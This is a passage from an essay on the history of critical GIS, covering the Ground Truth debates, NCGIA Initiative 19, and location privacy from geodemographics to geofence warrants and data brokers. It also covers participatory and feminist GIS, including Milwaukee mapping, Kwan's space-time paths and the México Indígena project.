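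This is good support for Sheppard, though it shows the influence of large institutions on data more clearly than on software. To show their influence on software, someone would have to write the kind of history Sheppard asked for, finding designs that developers could have pursued and explaining why they dropped them.

In the same special issue, Robert Rundstrom wrote about GIS and indigenous peoples. According to Pickles, he asked whether anyone should base decisions on GIS at all when the things that matter do not fit into it. This is a more radical position than GIS-2 because it allows for the possibility that some disputes should be settled without GIS. A national centre for GIS research was never likely to build a programme around that possibility.

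### *Ground Truth* and its readers

The book from the bar napkin, *Ground Truth* (Pickles, 1994), came out at about the same time and collected essays on the social implications of GIS. Guilford Press dates it 7 December 1994, although geographers usually cite it as 1995. Michael Curry wrote about the ethical problems that arise when nobody can say who authored a computer analysis or who is responsible for it. In the clinic example, the registry drew one layer, the water agency drew another, and a software company wrote the overlay routine. If the result is wrong, each can reasonably blame the others. Howard Veregin covered the unacknowledged effects of GIS on how geographers work, and Patrick McHaffie covered the mass production of maps. Other chapters were about geodemographics, which sorts neighbourhoods by the kind of people who live in them, and community mapping in South Africa.

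Many GIS researchers read the book as a condemnation of everything they did. O'Sullivan, who works in GIS himself, calls that perception "rather paranoid" and the chapters between Pickles's introduction and conclusion "unexceptionable". Michael Goodchild, the NCGIA's director, had written one of those chapters. But Pickles had written the introduction and conclusion in the language of social theory, and O'Sullivan thinks they gave many active GIS researchers all the excuse they needed to dismiss the rest.

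He gives Openshaw as his example. In 1997 Openshaw published a hostile eighteen-page review, *The Truth about Ground Truth*, in *Transactions in GIS*. At Friday Harbor, he had found that he understood what the critics wanted. Evidently he could accept the case for participation in a room of twenty people and still reject the theory behind it when he read it. Robin Flowerdew followed with a review in 1998 that Pickles remembers as "very scathing". Pickles also heard from Harris that somebody had stood up at a meeting of British geographers, held up the book and told the audience that it was a call to arms.

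Pickles recalls a warmer reception among students training in GIS, who in his view were "desperate for something like that" because their courses taught technique with very little context. He edited the book, so he probably heard more from students who liked it than from those who didn't.

### Initiative 19

Every NCGIA initiative followed much the same routine. Specialists met for a few days and published a research agenda, then staff, students and outside collaborators worked on that agenda and applied for further grants. NCGIA counted the published agendas among its more important contributions to GIS research. After the board approved Initiative 19 in 1995, the critics' questions went through the same routine.

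Harris and Weiner, both at West Virginia University, sent an open invitation on 27 October 1995. Applicants had five weeks to submit a position paper of 1,000 to 1,500 words, and the organisers planned to choose about 35 applicants. There was no fee, and the centre would cover room, board and most travel. The eight-member steering committee included three of the critics, Pickles, Sheppard and Curry, as well as David Mark and Helen Couclelis from the NCGIA's sites.

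NCGIA's *CALL for PAPERS* (1995) was blunt for an official document. It asked which ways of understanding the world GIS had incorporated and which it had "filtered out", and how unequal access to databases affected people's ability to use information for their own ends. It also asked how marginalised groups could bring their knowledge and hopes into decisions made with GIS, whether GIS could help settle conflicts more democratically, and what ethical and regulatory issues arose. The first of its three proposed subjects for study was "the administration and control of populations".

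All three charges against GIS appear in the call in some form. Neil Smith's complaint about the Gulf War does not, since the call doesn't mention armies. But military GIS did enter the initiative through its work on the history of the technology. Pickles told Crampton and Wilson that, as part of that work, Mark, a GIS researcher and one of the initiative's main promoters, studied the use of terrain mapping in cruise missiles.

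The specialists met from 2 to 5 March 1996 at a retreat centre in South Haven, Minnesota. The initiative produced seven research themes. The titles below are Sheppard's, from 2005, as O'Sullivan reports them, and the questions apply each theme to the clinic.

| Theme | A question it would raise about the clinic |
|---|---|
| The social history of GIS as a technology | Why does the parcel layer have a column for the owner and none for people who visit the spring? |
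| Relevance of GIS for community and grassroots perspectives | Could the families make a map of their own, and would the council look at it? |
| Privacy, access and ethics | Who may see a layer that shows where the spring is? |
| Gendering of GIS | Whose daily journeys did the planners have in mind when they decided what makes a site convenient? |
| GIS, environmental justice and political ecology | Do the same families lose out each time the council needs land? |
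| GIS and the human dimensions of global change | How will new building upstream alter the flood zone, and who will be living in it? |
| Alternative kinds of GIS | Could the software hold several outlines of the sacred ground, or a place with no outline? |

Some of these are research projects and others are closer to whole fields, and researchers later made much more progress on some than on others. Participants had doubts about the most popular one from the beginning. Craig and colleagues report that people at the Minnesota meeting questioned whether anyone could build a "bottom-up" GIS, and whether community participation would merely legitimize decisions that officials would make anyway. A librarian who attended asked in *A public participation approach to charting information spaces* (1997) how much useful information people were losing through the focus on digital technology. The community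 mapping work got the name "public participation GIS" at a later meeting in Orono, Maine, and soon outgrew the rest of the initiative.

The questions travelled beyond the NCGIA as well. The University Consortium for Geographic Information Science, an association of American universities, adopted them almost at once as research priorities. Robert McMaster had attended Friday Harbor and sat on Initiative 19's steering committee, and he drafted the consortium's first paper on the subject in June 1996, as McMaster, in *White Paper*, recalls. The consortium later reprinted its list in a revised paper, *GIS and Society*, and some of the wording differs from the call of 1995:

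| Call of October 1995 | Consortium's list |
|---|---|
| Alternative forms of representation that GIS has "filtered out" | Alternative forms that "remain to be explored and incorporated" |
| "Marginalized" social groups | "Non-involved" social groups |
| What ethical and regulatory issues arise | What ethical and legal restrictions there should be on access and use |

The first two changes remove the suggestion that anyone was at fault. Calling a group "non-involved" rather than "marginalised" no longer implies that someone pushed it aside, since it may have chosen not to take part. The third change strengthens the question by assuming that some restrictions are needed. McMaster had helped to run Initiative 19, so the milder wording probably did not come from opponents. He was writing for a wider audience and would have had his own reasons to choose uncontroversial words.

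The revised paper, from about 1998, is even more pointed. It criticises researchers for paying too much attention to how GIS affects society and too little to how society shapes GIS. It asks whether the dominant kinds of GIS won because they were efficient or because they suited large institutions, and who was hurt when an organisation adopted them. Sheppard had asked these questions in 1995, and a university consortium now published them as its research priorities.

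### GIS becomes a science

While the critics were organising, Goodchild was changing the field's name. By Pickles's account, Goodchild thought that geographers could no longer be at the centre of GIS, because so many other people now used it, and that geographers should study the ideas behind the software and the conditions under which others would use it. In 1992 Goodchild named this project geographic information science, or GIScience.

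The name "GIScience" could cover the critics' concerns. If the field includes the fundamental questions that the software raises, then the missing spring is as much a part of it as the accuracy of the flood line. But researchers could also use the name to ignore the critics, by working on fundamental questions about geometry or databases and leaving the people on the map to others. O'Sullivan suspects that the word "science" legitimized a move toward abstract technical work, far from the places where people use GIS.

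In 1997, Dawn Wright, Goodchild and James Proctor used the new name in the *Annals of the Association of American Geographers*, in a paper on whether GIS is a tool or a science. They drew on an argument on GIS-L and sorted the answers into three positions along a continuum. A person can use GIS as a tool for some other purpose, make the tool better, or study the basic issues its use raises. Only the last is clearly a science of its own. Under this scheme, the council's analyst is using the tool, the programmer who lets her store overlapping outlines is improving it, and someone who investigates whether an outline can represent a sacred place at all is doing GIScience.

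Pickles published a reply in the same issue. He told Crampton and Wilson that the original paper was possibly one of the "defensive manoeuvres" that circumstances occasionally called for. He thought it repeated extreme claims from the 1980s and brought back assumptions that people had spent several years questioning at Friday Harbor and in Initiative 19. His irritation is understandable, because Goodchild had been part of those discussions. Yet the scheme places the critics' questions at its most prestigious end. It does not settle who decides which issues count as basic, and for Pickles that was much of the dispute.

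The NCGIA's next large project partly settled it in the critics' favour. Project Varenius was a three-year programme, again with NSF money, to advance GIScience in three areas: how people think about geographic space, how to represent geographic concepts in computers, and the "geographies of the information society". Society, which had come nineteenth in the NCGIA's old numbering, was now one of three areas, and Sheppard, one of the leading critics, chaired its panel.

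In October 1998 Varenius held a workshop on public participation GIS in Santa Barbara. The organisers asked to hear about actual projects, including failures and cases in which a community's GIS had harmed the people it was supposed to help. One discussion group advised researchers to "realize that PPGIS may not change balance of power". The report by Craig and colleagues lists 38 participants, most of them professors. Nearly all gave a university or government address, and only one, Cheryl Parker of the South of Market Foundation in San Francisco, appears to have come from a neighbourhood organisation. The organisers knew this was a gap, since they had proposed a possible later conference for community groups, policy makers and software vendors.

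### Why many practitioners withdrew

Nadine Schuurman, who interviewed GIS researchers for her doctoral work in the late 1990s, wrote the best-known history of the period. In *Trouble in the Heartland* (2000), she divided the criticism into three waves. In the first, from 1990 to 1994, critics attacked GIS as positivist, and the debate was heated. In the second, from 1995, the debate grew calmer even as the number of critics increased, and the two sides began to cooperate, with Initiative 19 as the main result. In the third, toward the end of the decade, critics committed themselves to the technology and began working with it.

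The waves fit the meetings better than the journals. Openshaw's review, Flowerdew's review and the dispute over "tool or science" all date from 1997 and 1998, well into the period of cooperation. The people who went to workshops were getting along, but many of those who didn't go were as annoyed as ever or had stopped reading.

Schuurman's explanation for the second group is that the critics had not written for them. The critique affected academic GIS researchers, but it addressed other theorists in a vocabulary that people who worked with the software did not share. *Ground Truth* is a fair example. An analyst who opened it to find out what to change in her work had to get through Pickles's introduction first, and the early critics had mostly judged her theory of knowledge instead of giving her advice. Schuurman also told Pickles directly that he was criticising from the outside, and that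 critics needed to work "in and with the technology". Pickles later called this an important shift, but said he was not sure how productive it had been.

O'Sullivan reports a rough measure of the withdrawal by Schuurman and Mei-Po Kwan. They looked through four leading GIScience journals from 1995 to 2003 and found that only about 4 per cent of the articles referred to social or theoretical aspects of the technology. They left out *Ground Truth* and the 1995 special issue, which would have raised the total. They concluded that the field had lost whatever ground the social perspective had gained in the 1990s. That conclusion needs a matching count for earlier years, because the share before 1990 may well have been even lower. Still, the figure shows that social questions made up a much smaller share of what GIScience researchers published than the third they had been given in Varenius.

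Some of the critics withdrew too. Pickles took no part in Varenius, and he moved his research to South Africa and post-socialist Europe. "I think our job was done," he told Crampton and Wilson. Goodchild, meanwhile, was encouraging students to take up the work. When Schuurman interviewed him in January 1998, he said a new graduate student who wanted to succeed in geography should try to "straddle that fence" between human geography and GIS. He wrote the foreword to Schuurman's thesis when it appeared as a monograph in 1999.

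The advice proved sound for at least a few people. Schuurman, Sarah Elwood and Rina Ghose came to meetings or conference sessions connected with Initiative 19 and later got university posts in GIS and society. Pickles thinks the initiative contributed to American departments' willingness to hire them. Wilson, who asked him about this, could not think of similar appointments in Britain, where Taylor and Openshaw had started the argument.

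## Surveillance and location privacy, 1991 to 2026

Pickles criticized GIS over surveillance in 1991, several years before Initiative 19 made privacy one of its seven themes. His essay on GIS and the "surveillant society" traced the technology partly to surveillance and to the needs of armies on the battlefield. He recalls in *Arguments, debates, and dialogues* that the claim outraged many people in GIS, who took it as an attack on their credibility.

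Like military funding, the origins of GIS are a poor guide to what a council analyst does with it today. The part of the critique that has held up best concerns what companies can do with an address. Jon Goss and Michael Curry, who both wrote chapters for *Ground Truth*, developed this argument in the 1990s.

### Judging households by their neighbours

In *Rethinking privacy in a geocoded world*, Curry traces the business of mapping households for marketing to two American systems that officials built for other reasons. The Postal Service introduced ZIP codes in the 1960s to sort mail faster. The Census Bureau made computer files that tied street names and ranges of house numbers to map coordinates, so that software could place number 150 about halfway along a block running from 100 to 200. Attaching coordinates to an address is called geocoding. By combining the census files with postal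 address lists, marketers could map almost any American household.

Geodemographics companies exploit the tendency of similar people to live near each other, an instance of Tobler's law. They use census results, surveys and purchase records to sort neighbourhoods into a small number of types, then attribute the traits of each type to every household in it. Curry stresses that such a profile describes what a household is "probably like".

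Suppose a company's profile of a neighbourhood fits 70 percent of its 1,000 households. The company then describes 300 households wrongly. The error grows if the profile combines several traits. If 70 percent of households rent, 70 percent have young children and 70 percent are in debt, and the three traits are independent, only 34 percent of households have all three.

A company can make money despite these errors. If only 20 percent of households nationwide fit the profile, an advertiser who picks this neighbourhood reaches 700 likely customers per thousand letters instead of 200. The other 300 households just receive a brochure they don't want. But Curry reports that companies also used profiles to decide which households to offer credit, and Pickles noted in the late 1990s that insurers were using GIS maps for new forms of redlining, the practice of refusing or overcharging whole districts.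 In those cases, the company's mistake can lead to the 300 households being refused credit or insurance, or being overcharged.

Better data would not solve the problem. If the profile fitted 95 percent of the 1,000 households, the company would misdescribe only 50 of them, but it would know something about the other 950 that they may never have chosen to tell it. Goss called one of his 1995 articles *We know who you are and we know where you live*. The claim to know who people are is an exaggeration when the profile fits 70 percent of households, but it becomes more accurate and more threatening at 95 percent.

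Existing privacy law was poorly suited to this. In the 1970s, the United States and much of western Europe adopted rules based on what Curry calls the fair information principles. An organisation had to disclose that it kept records on people, let them see and correct their own records, and use the data only for the purpose it had collected them for. A woman can use these rules to show that she never missed a loan payment, but not to correct a statement that people on her street probably miss payments, because that statement may be true. Curry adds that American companies moved toward household profiles partly because the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 had restricted what they could collect about individuals.

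Public anger sometimes worked better. In 1990 the software company Lotus announced MarketPlace, which would have given small businesses the household profiles that large companies already bought. According to Curry, Lotus dropped it because more than 30,000 requests came in from people who wanted their details removed. The large companies kept their profiles, however, and the industry grew. *Geodemographics*, a page from the UK's Market Research Society (MRS), counts one neighbourhood classification in the UK in 1979 and around 40 geodemographic products now, some of which describe single households or individuals. *Inflated granularity* (Dalton and Thatcher, 2015) treats geodemographics as the ancestor of marketing based on large stores of location data, whose sellers promise to reach individuals instead of the areas that the older systems reached.

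Curry told GIS users that being careful was not enough. He suggested treating neighbourhood data as personal once somebody joins it to a named individual, which would have outlawed much of direct marketing. He also asked them to question whether they needed to geocode their data at all, since a data set without coordinates is harder to join to others. This is sensible advice for a researcher storing survey data, but a marketing company would have been hard to persuade because its business depended on joining data sets.

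### Hiding a point in a crowd

Health researchers could not follow Curry's advice to leave out coordinates, because they needed to know whether cases of a disease clustered near a road or a factory. In 1999 Marc Armstrong, Gerard Rushton and Dale Zimmerman described ways to alter the coordinates in health records enough to protect patients' privacy while keeping the pattern useful. These methods are now called geomasking.

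In the simplest version, the researcher picks a radius r and moves each patient's point to a random spot within that distance of home. Anyone who sees the published map and knows r can work out only that the patient lives somewhere in a circle of radius r around the new point. The circle's area is πr², so if d people live in each square kilometre, the patient could be any of about πr²d people. The table shows how much protection a radius of 200 metres gives, and how large a radius would give the same protection everywhere.

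| People per square kilometre | Crowd within 200 metres | Radius needed for a crowd of 251 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 251 | 200 metres |
| 500 | 63 | 400 metres |
| 5 | 0.6 | 4 kilometres |

At five people per square kilometre, fewer than one person on average lives within the masking distance, so the house nearest the masked point will often be the patient's. The researcher could move rural points by up to four kilometres, but then a patient who lives beside a polluted stream may appear in the next valley, and the map is no longer much use for finding the cause of the illness.

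Even the crowd of 251 is optimistic, because it counts everybody in the circle. A reader who knows that the patient is a girl under five may have only a handful of candidates left. Publishing repeatedly also weakens the protection. If a health department releases a new map each year and gives every point a new random shift, a reader can average the positions shown for the same patient. With a 200-metre radius, a single masked point has a typical error of 100 metres along each axis, but the average of 25 such points has an error of only 20 metres, which may be enough to identify the house. The department can prevent this by choosing one random shift per patient and reusing it.

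Later methods set the level of protection first and then work out how much to change the data. Under k-anonymity, a data holder releases a record only if at least k people share the same description. For locations, that means enlarging the reported area until it contains k people, so the area is larger in the countryside. But if all k people were at a cancer clinic, a reader can learn that the person was there without knowing which of the k they were.

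In 2013, Miguel Andrés and colleagues proposed a stricter method, geo-indistinguishability, which limits how much anyone can learn from a reported location, whatever else they know. The method adds random noise so that, for any two possible true locations a distance D apart, the chance of producing a particular report from one is at most e^(εD) times the chance of producing it from the other. The data holder chooses ε, and a smaller value means more noise and more privacy.

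Suppose the data holder sets ε so that the limit is 4 for two houses 200 metres apart. Someone who thought both houses equally likely before reading a report can then favour one by at most four to one afterwards. The noise moves a report by about 290 metres on average. For two places two kilometres apart, the limit is 4 to the tenth power, or about a million, so the method does almost nothing to hide which part of town someone is in. Ten separate reports from the same house also raise the limit for the two neighbouring houses to about a million.

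That weakness is serious because a phone reports its location all day. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of records for 1.5 million mobile phone users, which gave each person's hourly location to the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 percent of the people. An attacker has to learn those points from another source, but an employer knows where someone works, and anyone who knows a home address can guess where the phone is at night. Removing names from phone location records therefore gives very little protection.

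### Geoslavery

The strongest warning about tracking came from inside GIS. In 2003 Jerome Dobson, who had promised twenty years earlier that automation would make geography more viable, published an article with Peter Fisher called *Geoslavery*. They defined geoslavery as one person secretly or forcibly monitoring and controlling where another goes. According to a University of Kansas press release quoted in Reason's *Slip Sliding Toward Geoslavery?*, someone could follow a person's movements with a GIS, a satellite positioning receiver and a radio, and an implant or bracelet could give that person an electric shock for stepping out of line.

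Dobson and Fisher said they were concentrating on the dangers because advertisers would describe the benefits. They accepted that people would adopt tracking devices anyway and called for safeguards.

Their scenario was half right. Hundreds of millions of people now carry a device that records their movements, but they bought it themselves, and it does not give shocks. The word "slavery" also implies a single master who wants to control one victim. That is a fairly good description of an abusive husband who tracks his wife's phone, but a poor one of a company that sells the movements of millions of strangers and has little interest in where any one of them goes.

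In 2006, O'Sullivan thought the term might seem alarmist, but found it thought-provoking that two established GIScience researchers had used it. He wrote that some researchers were responding to the tracking problem by developing ways to blur location data, partly because privacy worries were slowing the spread of location-based phone services. Others had proposed ethical standards. He found it hard to believe that either response would hold back round-the-clock surveillance of much of the population for long, because governments were preoccupied with security and tracking had real benefits, such as live traffic information.

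The blurring research illustrates his point. If it succeeded, people would worry less and use more location services, which would produce more data. Each location report might become more private while the number of reports grew enormously.

O'Sullivan's warning about surveillance was right. By 2019, Google's Location History service was recording its users' positions about every two minutes. GIS teachers have continued to teach the warning. The University of Twente lists "Explain the argument that human tracking systems enable geoslavery" as a learning outcome, and UCGIS, the university consortium that took up Initiative 19's questions, covers location privacy in its reference work for the field.

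### Police maps and the geofence

Police forces use location data mainly to decide where to send officers and to find suspects. To decide where to send officers, an analyst plots recorded offences on a map, and software identifies the streets where they are densest. The abstract of an article on crime mapping, reposted on Zhibit's *Currently Happening Presently Now*, describes this as a way of governing in which officials establish what is statistically normal and then assess risks and threats against it.

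A crime map can also mislead the police who made it. Suppose two districts, north and south, each have 100 drug offences a month, and equal patrols detect ten in each. The police then double patrols in the north and halve them in the south. They now detect twenty offences in the north and five in the south, so the next map shows four times as much drug crime in the north, although nothing about the residents has changed. Burglary maps are less distorted because victims report burglaries whether or not an officer is nearby. An analyst who knows where the records came from can correct for some of the distortion, and Taylor and Overton were asking for this kind of habit in 1991.

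Police have looked for suspects by drawing a circle, called a geofence, around a crime scene and demanding the records of every phone inside it. The practice reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres. Google first supplied an hour of locations without names. The officers narrowed the list, received two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including movements outside the circle, and narrowed it again. Google then identified three users, including Okello Chatrie.

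The procedure is geomasking in reverse. In a district with 2,000 people per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of 150 metres contains about 141 residents. The police used the phones' movements to narrow the crowd to a few names. Geomasking could not have protected Chatrie, since Google held the exact locations. The technique protects people from readers of a published map, but not from whoever owns the original data or anyone who can compel the owner to hand it over.

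The government argued that obtaining only two hours of location data was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the state. It also argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google collect the data. The Court rejected both arguments, noting that even a short record can reveal someone's politics, religion or sex life, and that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on. It relied heavily on its 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States*, which protected the less precise location records that phone companies keep.

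Curry had described an earlier change of the same kind. In 1928 the Court held that tapping a telephone line was not a search, because the wires ran outside the house. It did not protect a caller in a public telephone booth until 1967. He also thought that American courts had since treated the loss of privacy as a natural result of new technology. *Chatrie* is a clear exception, at least where the police are concerned.

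In *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Crocker and Lynch (2026) welcomed the ruling and emphasised that it covers short periods. But Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*, notes that police can still seek a warrant for location histories after the 6–3 decision. The case did not involve data that agencies buy.

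Google had already changed its system by then. In December 2023 it announced that it would store location histories on users' own phones by default. The company probably wanted to stop receiving geofence warrants. This technical fix worked because Google gave up its central store of data, which no outside researcher could have made it do.

### The trade in phone locations

Companies that want location data can usually buy it. Phone apps collect it, and data brokers combine it with other records and sell it. *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (Scaturro and Zenda, 2026) describes Chris McQueen of San Diego, who kept seeing advertisements for juice cleanses and unproven cancer clinics during hospital visits after finishing treatment for leukaemia. McQueen blames location tracking, though something else, such as web searches, could explain the advertisements. Companies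 do sell this kind of data, however. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, told one data company to stop selling records of visits to hospitals, dialysis clinics and abortion clinics, which it had gathered from hundreds of millions of devices.

Other brokers can largely continue as before. HIPAA, the main American medical privacy law, does not cover the location data from a phone in a hospital waiting room. A broker can use the building and the number of visits to guess a diagnosis that the hospital has to keep confidential. Curry described the same gap in the 1990s, with ZIP codes rather than phones.

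Regulators won a significant case in June 2026. Techdirt's *location data* page reports that the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the Federal Communications Commission, which had tried to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations without properly telling them. *Privacy on the Map (Part 2)* (Alajaji, 2026), written for the EFF, lists new state restrictions in Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia, and calls this a turning point. That may be premature, since a broker barred from a sale in one state can often make it in another.

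Congress has not passed a general privacy law. Techdirt's *Enemies Are Exploiting Unregulated Data Broker Location Data* (2026) blames industry lobbying and the government's own use of the data. It is an angry opinion piece, but the second explanation is plausible, because an agency that can buy location records has less reason to want the sales stopped. The article is mainly about how the unregulated market has let hostile forces use brokers' data to target American troops. Critics in the 1990s had already worried about armies using GIS to find people.

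Most of the privacy protections that bind police and companies have therefore come from law. GIS researchers explained the danger early and found good ways to protect the data they published. But they did not own the phone records, and brokers had no reason to blur location data that was valuable because it was precise. Legal protection for those records came late, with *Chatrie* coming 35 years after Pickles's essay, and the law still does not restrict most commercial profiling.

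Public pressure has sometimes worked faster, as it did with Lotus, but it requires people to know which company to pressure. The people who wrote to Lotus knew the company and its product, whereas few patients could name any of the brokers that sell their location.

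## Participatory and feminist GIS, 1996 to 2010

Community mapping was the easiest of Initiative 19's themes to act on, because a GIS researcher could offer to make maps with a residents' group. Public participation GIS got its name at a workshop in Orono from 10 to 13 July 1996, four months after the specialists met in Minnesota. Many people now call it participatory GIS, meaning mapping in which the people affected help define the questions, supply the data or make the maps.

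### The 2002 collection

In 2002 Craig, Harris and Weiner, who had reported on the 1998 Santa Barbara workshop, published *Community Participation and Geographic Information Systems*, an edited collection that O'Sullivan calls the key text on the subject. Its 28 chapters range from community forestry in Nepal to resistance to gentrification in San Francisco. Cheryl Parker, apparently the only person from a neighbourhood organisation at the 1998 workshop, co-wrote the San Francisco chapter. Another chapter listed more than 60 programmes that supplied local data to community groups in the United States. Universities, chambers of commerce and non-profit foundations ran most of them, so residents usually depended on these institutions' staff and computers.

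Jack Dangermond of Esri also wrote a chapter, in which he claimed that GIS was "bringing people closer to their worlds" and empowering them to shape their future. O'Sullivan found this jarring and thought it was the kind of corporate hype that the editors and the early critics had both complained about. Dangermond had software to sell, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence that communities were gaining power. It does show that a vendor could comfortably endorse participation, which would have been harder with the fuller idea of GIS-2, which required software to preserve disputes.

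The editors worried about this themselves. Their introduction credited the critique of GIS with starting a "flood" of community projects, but they feared that the growth of these projects could end up "submerging a critical theory of GIS". They wanted people to keep arguing about the political economy of GIS and its theory of knowledge. Pickles later made a similar complaint, that "outreach" had taken over GIS-2. A university can run an outreach project every year, with students making maps for a local group, and never ask why the group needs a university to get public records.

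By 2006 critical theory was doing less well than participatory mapping. O'Sullivan wrote that the breadth of the participatory work was hard to exaggerate, while the social history of GIS was the most visibly absent of Initiative 19's themes. He attributes the gap mainly to Pickles, Goss and McHaffie having moved on to other research. If he is right, participatory mapping grew while theory was short of people, and may not have displaced it.

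### From a question to a decision in Milwaukee

Rina Ghose's 2001 study of an inner-city neighbourhood in Milwaukee shows how such a project worked. Residents wanted to know where the boarded-up houses, vacant lots and rubbish-filled properties were, because these endangered health and safety. They also wanted to find the landlords responsible. They collected some data through their own surveys and got the rest from public records, which planning offices could normally obtain far more easily than residents could. A university team helped them build the databases and taught them to use ArcView, a desktop GIS made by Esri.

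A short query can find absentee landlords. It compares each owner's postal address with the address of the property and keeps the parcels where the two differ. A second step keeps only those with a recorded building code violation. A resident who can do this can bring a list of addresses to a meeting with the city, and the list is harder to dismiss than a general complaint about the area.

Only the city can order repairs or fine an owner. The residents had chosen the question and part of the data, but the city had decided what counted as a breach and would decide which breaches to pursue. If officials had ignored the list, the houses would have stayed empty even though the residents had made a good map.

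The project also suited the software unusually well. A house has a definite outline and a registered owner, so it was easier to draw than the sacred ground on parcel C.

### Whether communities gained power

In 2005, Jon Corbett and Peter Keller proposed a way to judge such projects. They distinguished empowerment, an actual increase in people's influence, from the capacity for it, such as new skills and information. They looked for both in individuals and in communities. In Milwaukee, residents who learned to run a query gained capacity, but they gained influence only if the city then treated them differently.

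Most of the benefits reported in the evaluations are gains in capacity. But a project can increase a community's power while reducing that of some members. Sarah Elwood studied a neighbourhood association in Minneapolis and found that GIS helped it deal with the city but also made its own discussions more technical, which put some residents at a disadvantage.

People who start a project can also lose control of it when it succeeds. On Long Island, New York, women campaigned for research into breast cancer in their area, and their activism grew into a large funded study that used GIS. O'Sullivan reports that Sara McLafferty, who described the project in 2002, drew attention to how quickly the power GIS gives individuals and communities can shift once bigger institutions get involved. The study was much more capable than one the women could have run themselves, but they had less control over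 its research questions.

Later work has mostly examined online surveys in which residents mark places on a map for planners. In 2019 Maarit Kahila-Tani, Marketta Kyttä and Stan Geertman reviewed more than 200 such planning projects. They found that the surveys were a good way to gather local knowledge from large numbers of people, but that it was harder to get the results to influence the final plan. Renee Sieber had called an earlier version of this practice "top-down" participatory GIS, because officials ask the questions and keep the analysis. AI companies generally do the same when they invite public input into their models.

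There is good evidence that participatory GIS helped people learn skills and obtain records they had lacked. The evidence on whether councils acted differently is much thinner, and it doesn't establish how often participatory GIS changes a decision. Measuring that would require comparing neighbourhoods that made maps with similar ones that organised without them, because a group energetic enough to learn ArcView might have won its case anyway.

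### Mei-Po Kwan's maps of women's days

Feminist geographers also turned the critique into a method, although they were more interested in what GIS could show than in who used it. Mei-Po Kwan used GIS to map women's daily movements. Her diagrams are three-dimensional, with an ordinary map as the base and the time of day as the height. A woman's line rises vertically while she stays at home. When she travels, it slants toward her destination, and the faster she goes, the flatter the slant. The Swedish geographer Torsten Hägerstrand had devised these space-time paths decades earlier, and GIS allowed Kwan to draw many of them at once over a detailed map of a city.

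Such paths can expose a mistake that the council could easily make about its clinic. Suppose it counts everyone within a half-hour drive as served. A woman finishes work at 5.00 and has to collect her child from a nursery, 30 minutes away, by 5.45. An appointment takes 20 minutes. She can fit one in only if

*time from work to clinic + 20 minutes + time from clinic to nursery ≤ 45 minutes.*

The two journeys together can take no more than 25 minutes, but the direct drive alone takes 30, so she can't use any clinic, even one next door to her office. A colleague who makes the same drive but doesn't have to arrive until 7.00 can spend up to 100 minutes on the two journeys and could use almost any clinic in the district. An overlay of distances shows the two as equally well served. More women than men have to collect children, so this error mainly affects women.

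Hägerstrand knew that his paths left out people's inner experience. He wrote that at the tip of each path is "a living body, endowed with memories, feelings, knowledge, imagination and goals", which he thought too rich for any system of symbols. Kwan accepted that GIS gives priority to the physical body, but argued that feminists could still use it to reveal how women live. In 2008 she tried to restore some of the missing experience by publishing a map of one Muslim woman's movements around Columbus, Ohio, after the attacks of September 2001, with colours showing how dangerous places felt to the woman. The map conveys much more than Brown and Knopp's plain points, but it still needed long interviews, and the colours summarise what the woman said in them.

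The method also makes the surveillance problem worse. Four places and times can be enough to single out a phone user, and one of Kwan's paths contains many more. O'Sullivan noted that data on individuals' movements raised much larger privacy concerns than older sources such as the census, and that even researchers in tightly controlled academic settings were struggling with those concerns. A study participant can at least agree to be recorded and ask how the researcher will store the data.

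Kwan's maps appeared in a 2002 special section of *Gender, Place and Culture*. In the same section, Nadine Schuurman and the feminist geographer Geraldine Pratt argued that too much of the earlier criticism had set GIS against social theory, as if a geographer had to pick one. They wanted critics to challenge the assumptions behind GIS "while remaining invested in the subject", meaning that critics should care whether GIS gets better and know how people use it.

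The advantage of this kind of criticism is that the council's analyst can act on it by adding working hours and nursery times to her layers, whereas she has no use for an essay that calls her work positivist. This may also explain why feminist GIS produced new methods when *Ground Truth* mostly produced reviews. The drawback is that someone who has built a career on improving GIS will find it hard to conclude that people should sometimes not use it, a possibility Robert Rundstrom had raised as a question in 1995.

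### The army and the village maps

The question Rundstrom had raised in writing about indigenous peoples came up again in Mexico, in a project that met almost any definition of participatory GIS. The project, México Indígena, was the first of the American Geographical Society's (AGS) Bowman Expeditions. The AGS's president, Jerome Dobson, had warned about geoslavery two years before the project began. *On the (re)militarization of geography* (Finn 2014) quotes newsletter columns in which Dobson blamed America's foreign policy blunders mainly on ignorance of geography. He proposed to remedy this by sending a professor and two or three graduate students to every country in the world, at a cost of $125 million a year.

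Dobson found supporters at the Foreign Military Studies Office (FMSO), a small US Army research centre at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. The Defense Department gave the first expedition more than $500,000, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Exploring the world anew* (October 2006). By 2009 the whole programme had received about $2.5 million. By the American Geographical Society's own account, a company called Radiance administered the contracts, and Mexican agencies and the Fulbright programme also contributed.

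Peter Herlihy of the University of Kansas led the project from 2005 to 2008. He had spent about two decades on participatory mapping in Central America, where he had helped indigenous groups in Panama and Honduras win recognition of their land. In Mexico, he wanted to study PROCEDE, a huge government programme that was surveying and certifying land that villages held in common. His team concluded that the programme could benefit some people but threatened indigenous ways of life by making private ownership easier. Many of the team's later critics agreed with them about this.

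In *AGS Bowman Expedition México Indígena Ethics*, Herlihy describes how the team worked. The researchers first presented the project to a village's assembly, its highest authority, and went ahead only if it agreed. The assembly then elected local investigators, whom the project paid. They recorded trails, streams, boundaries and other sites with GPS receivers and sketch maps, and older villagers supplied place names that were going out of use. The team combined this with the government's topographic maps and the boundaries in the national land registry. Villagers checked the maps before the team published them on paper and online. Eleven villages took part, nine in the Huasteca region of San Luis Potosí and two Zapotec villages, San Miguel Tiltepec and San Juan Yagila, in the mountains of Oaxaca.

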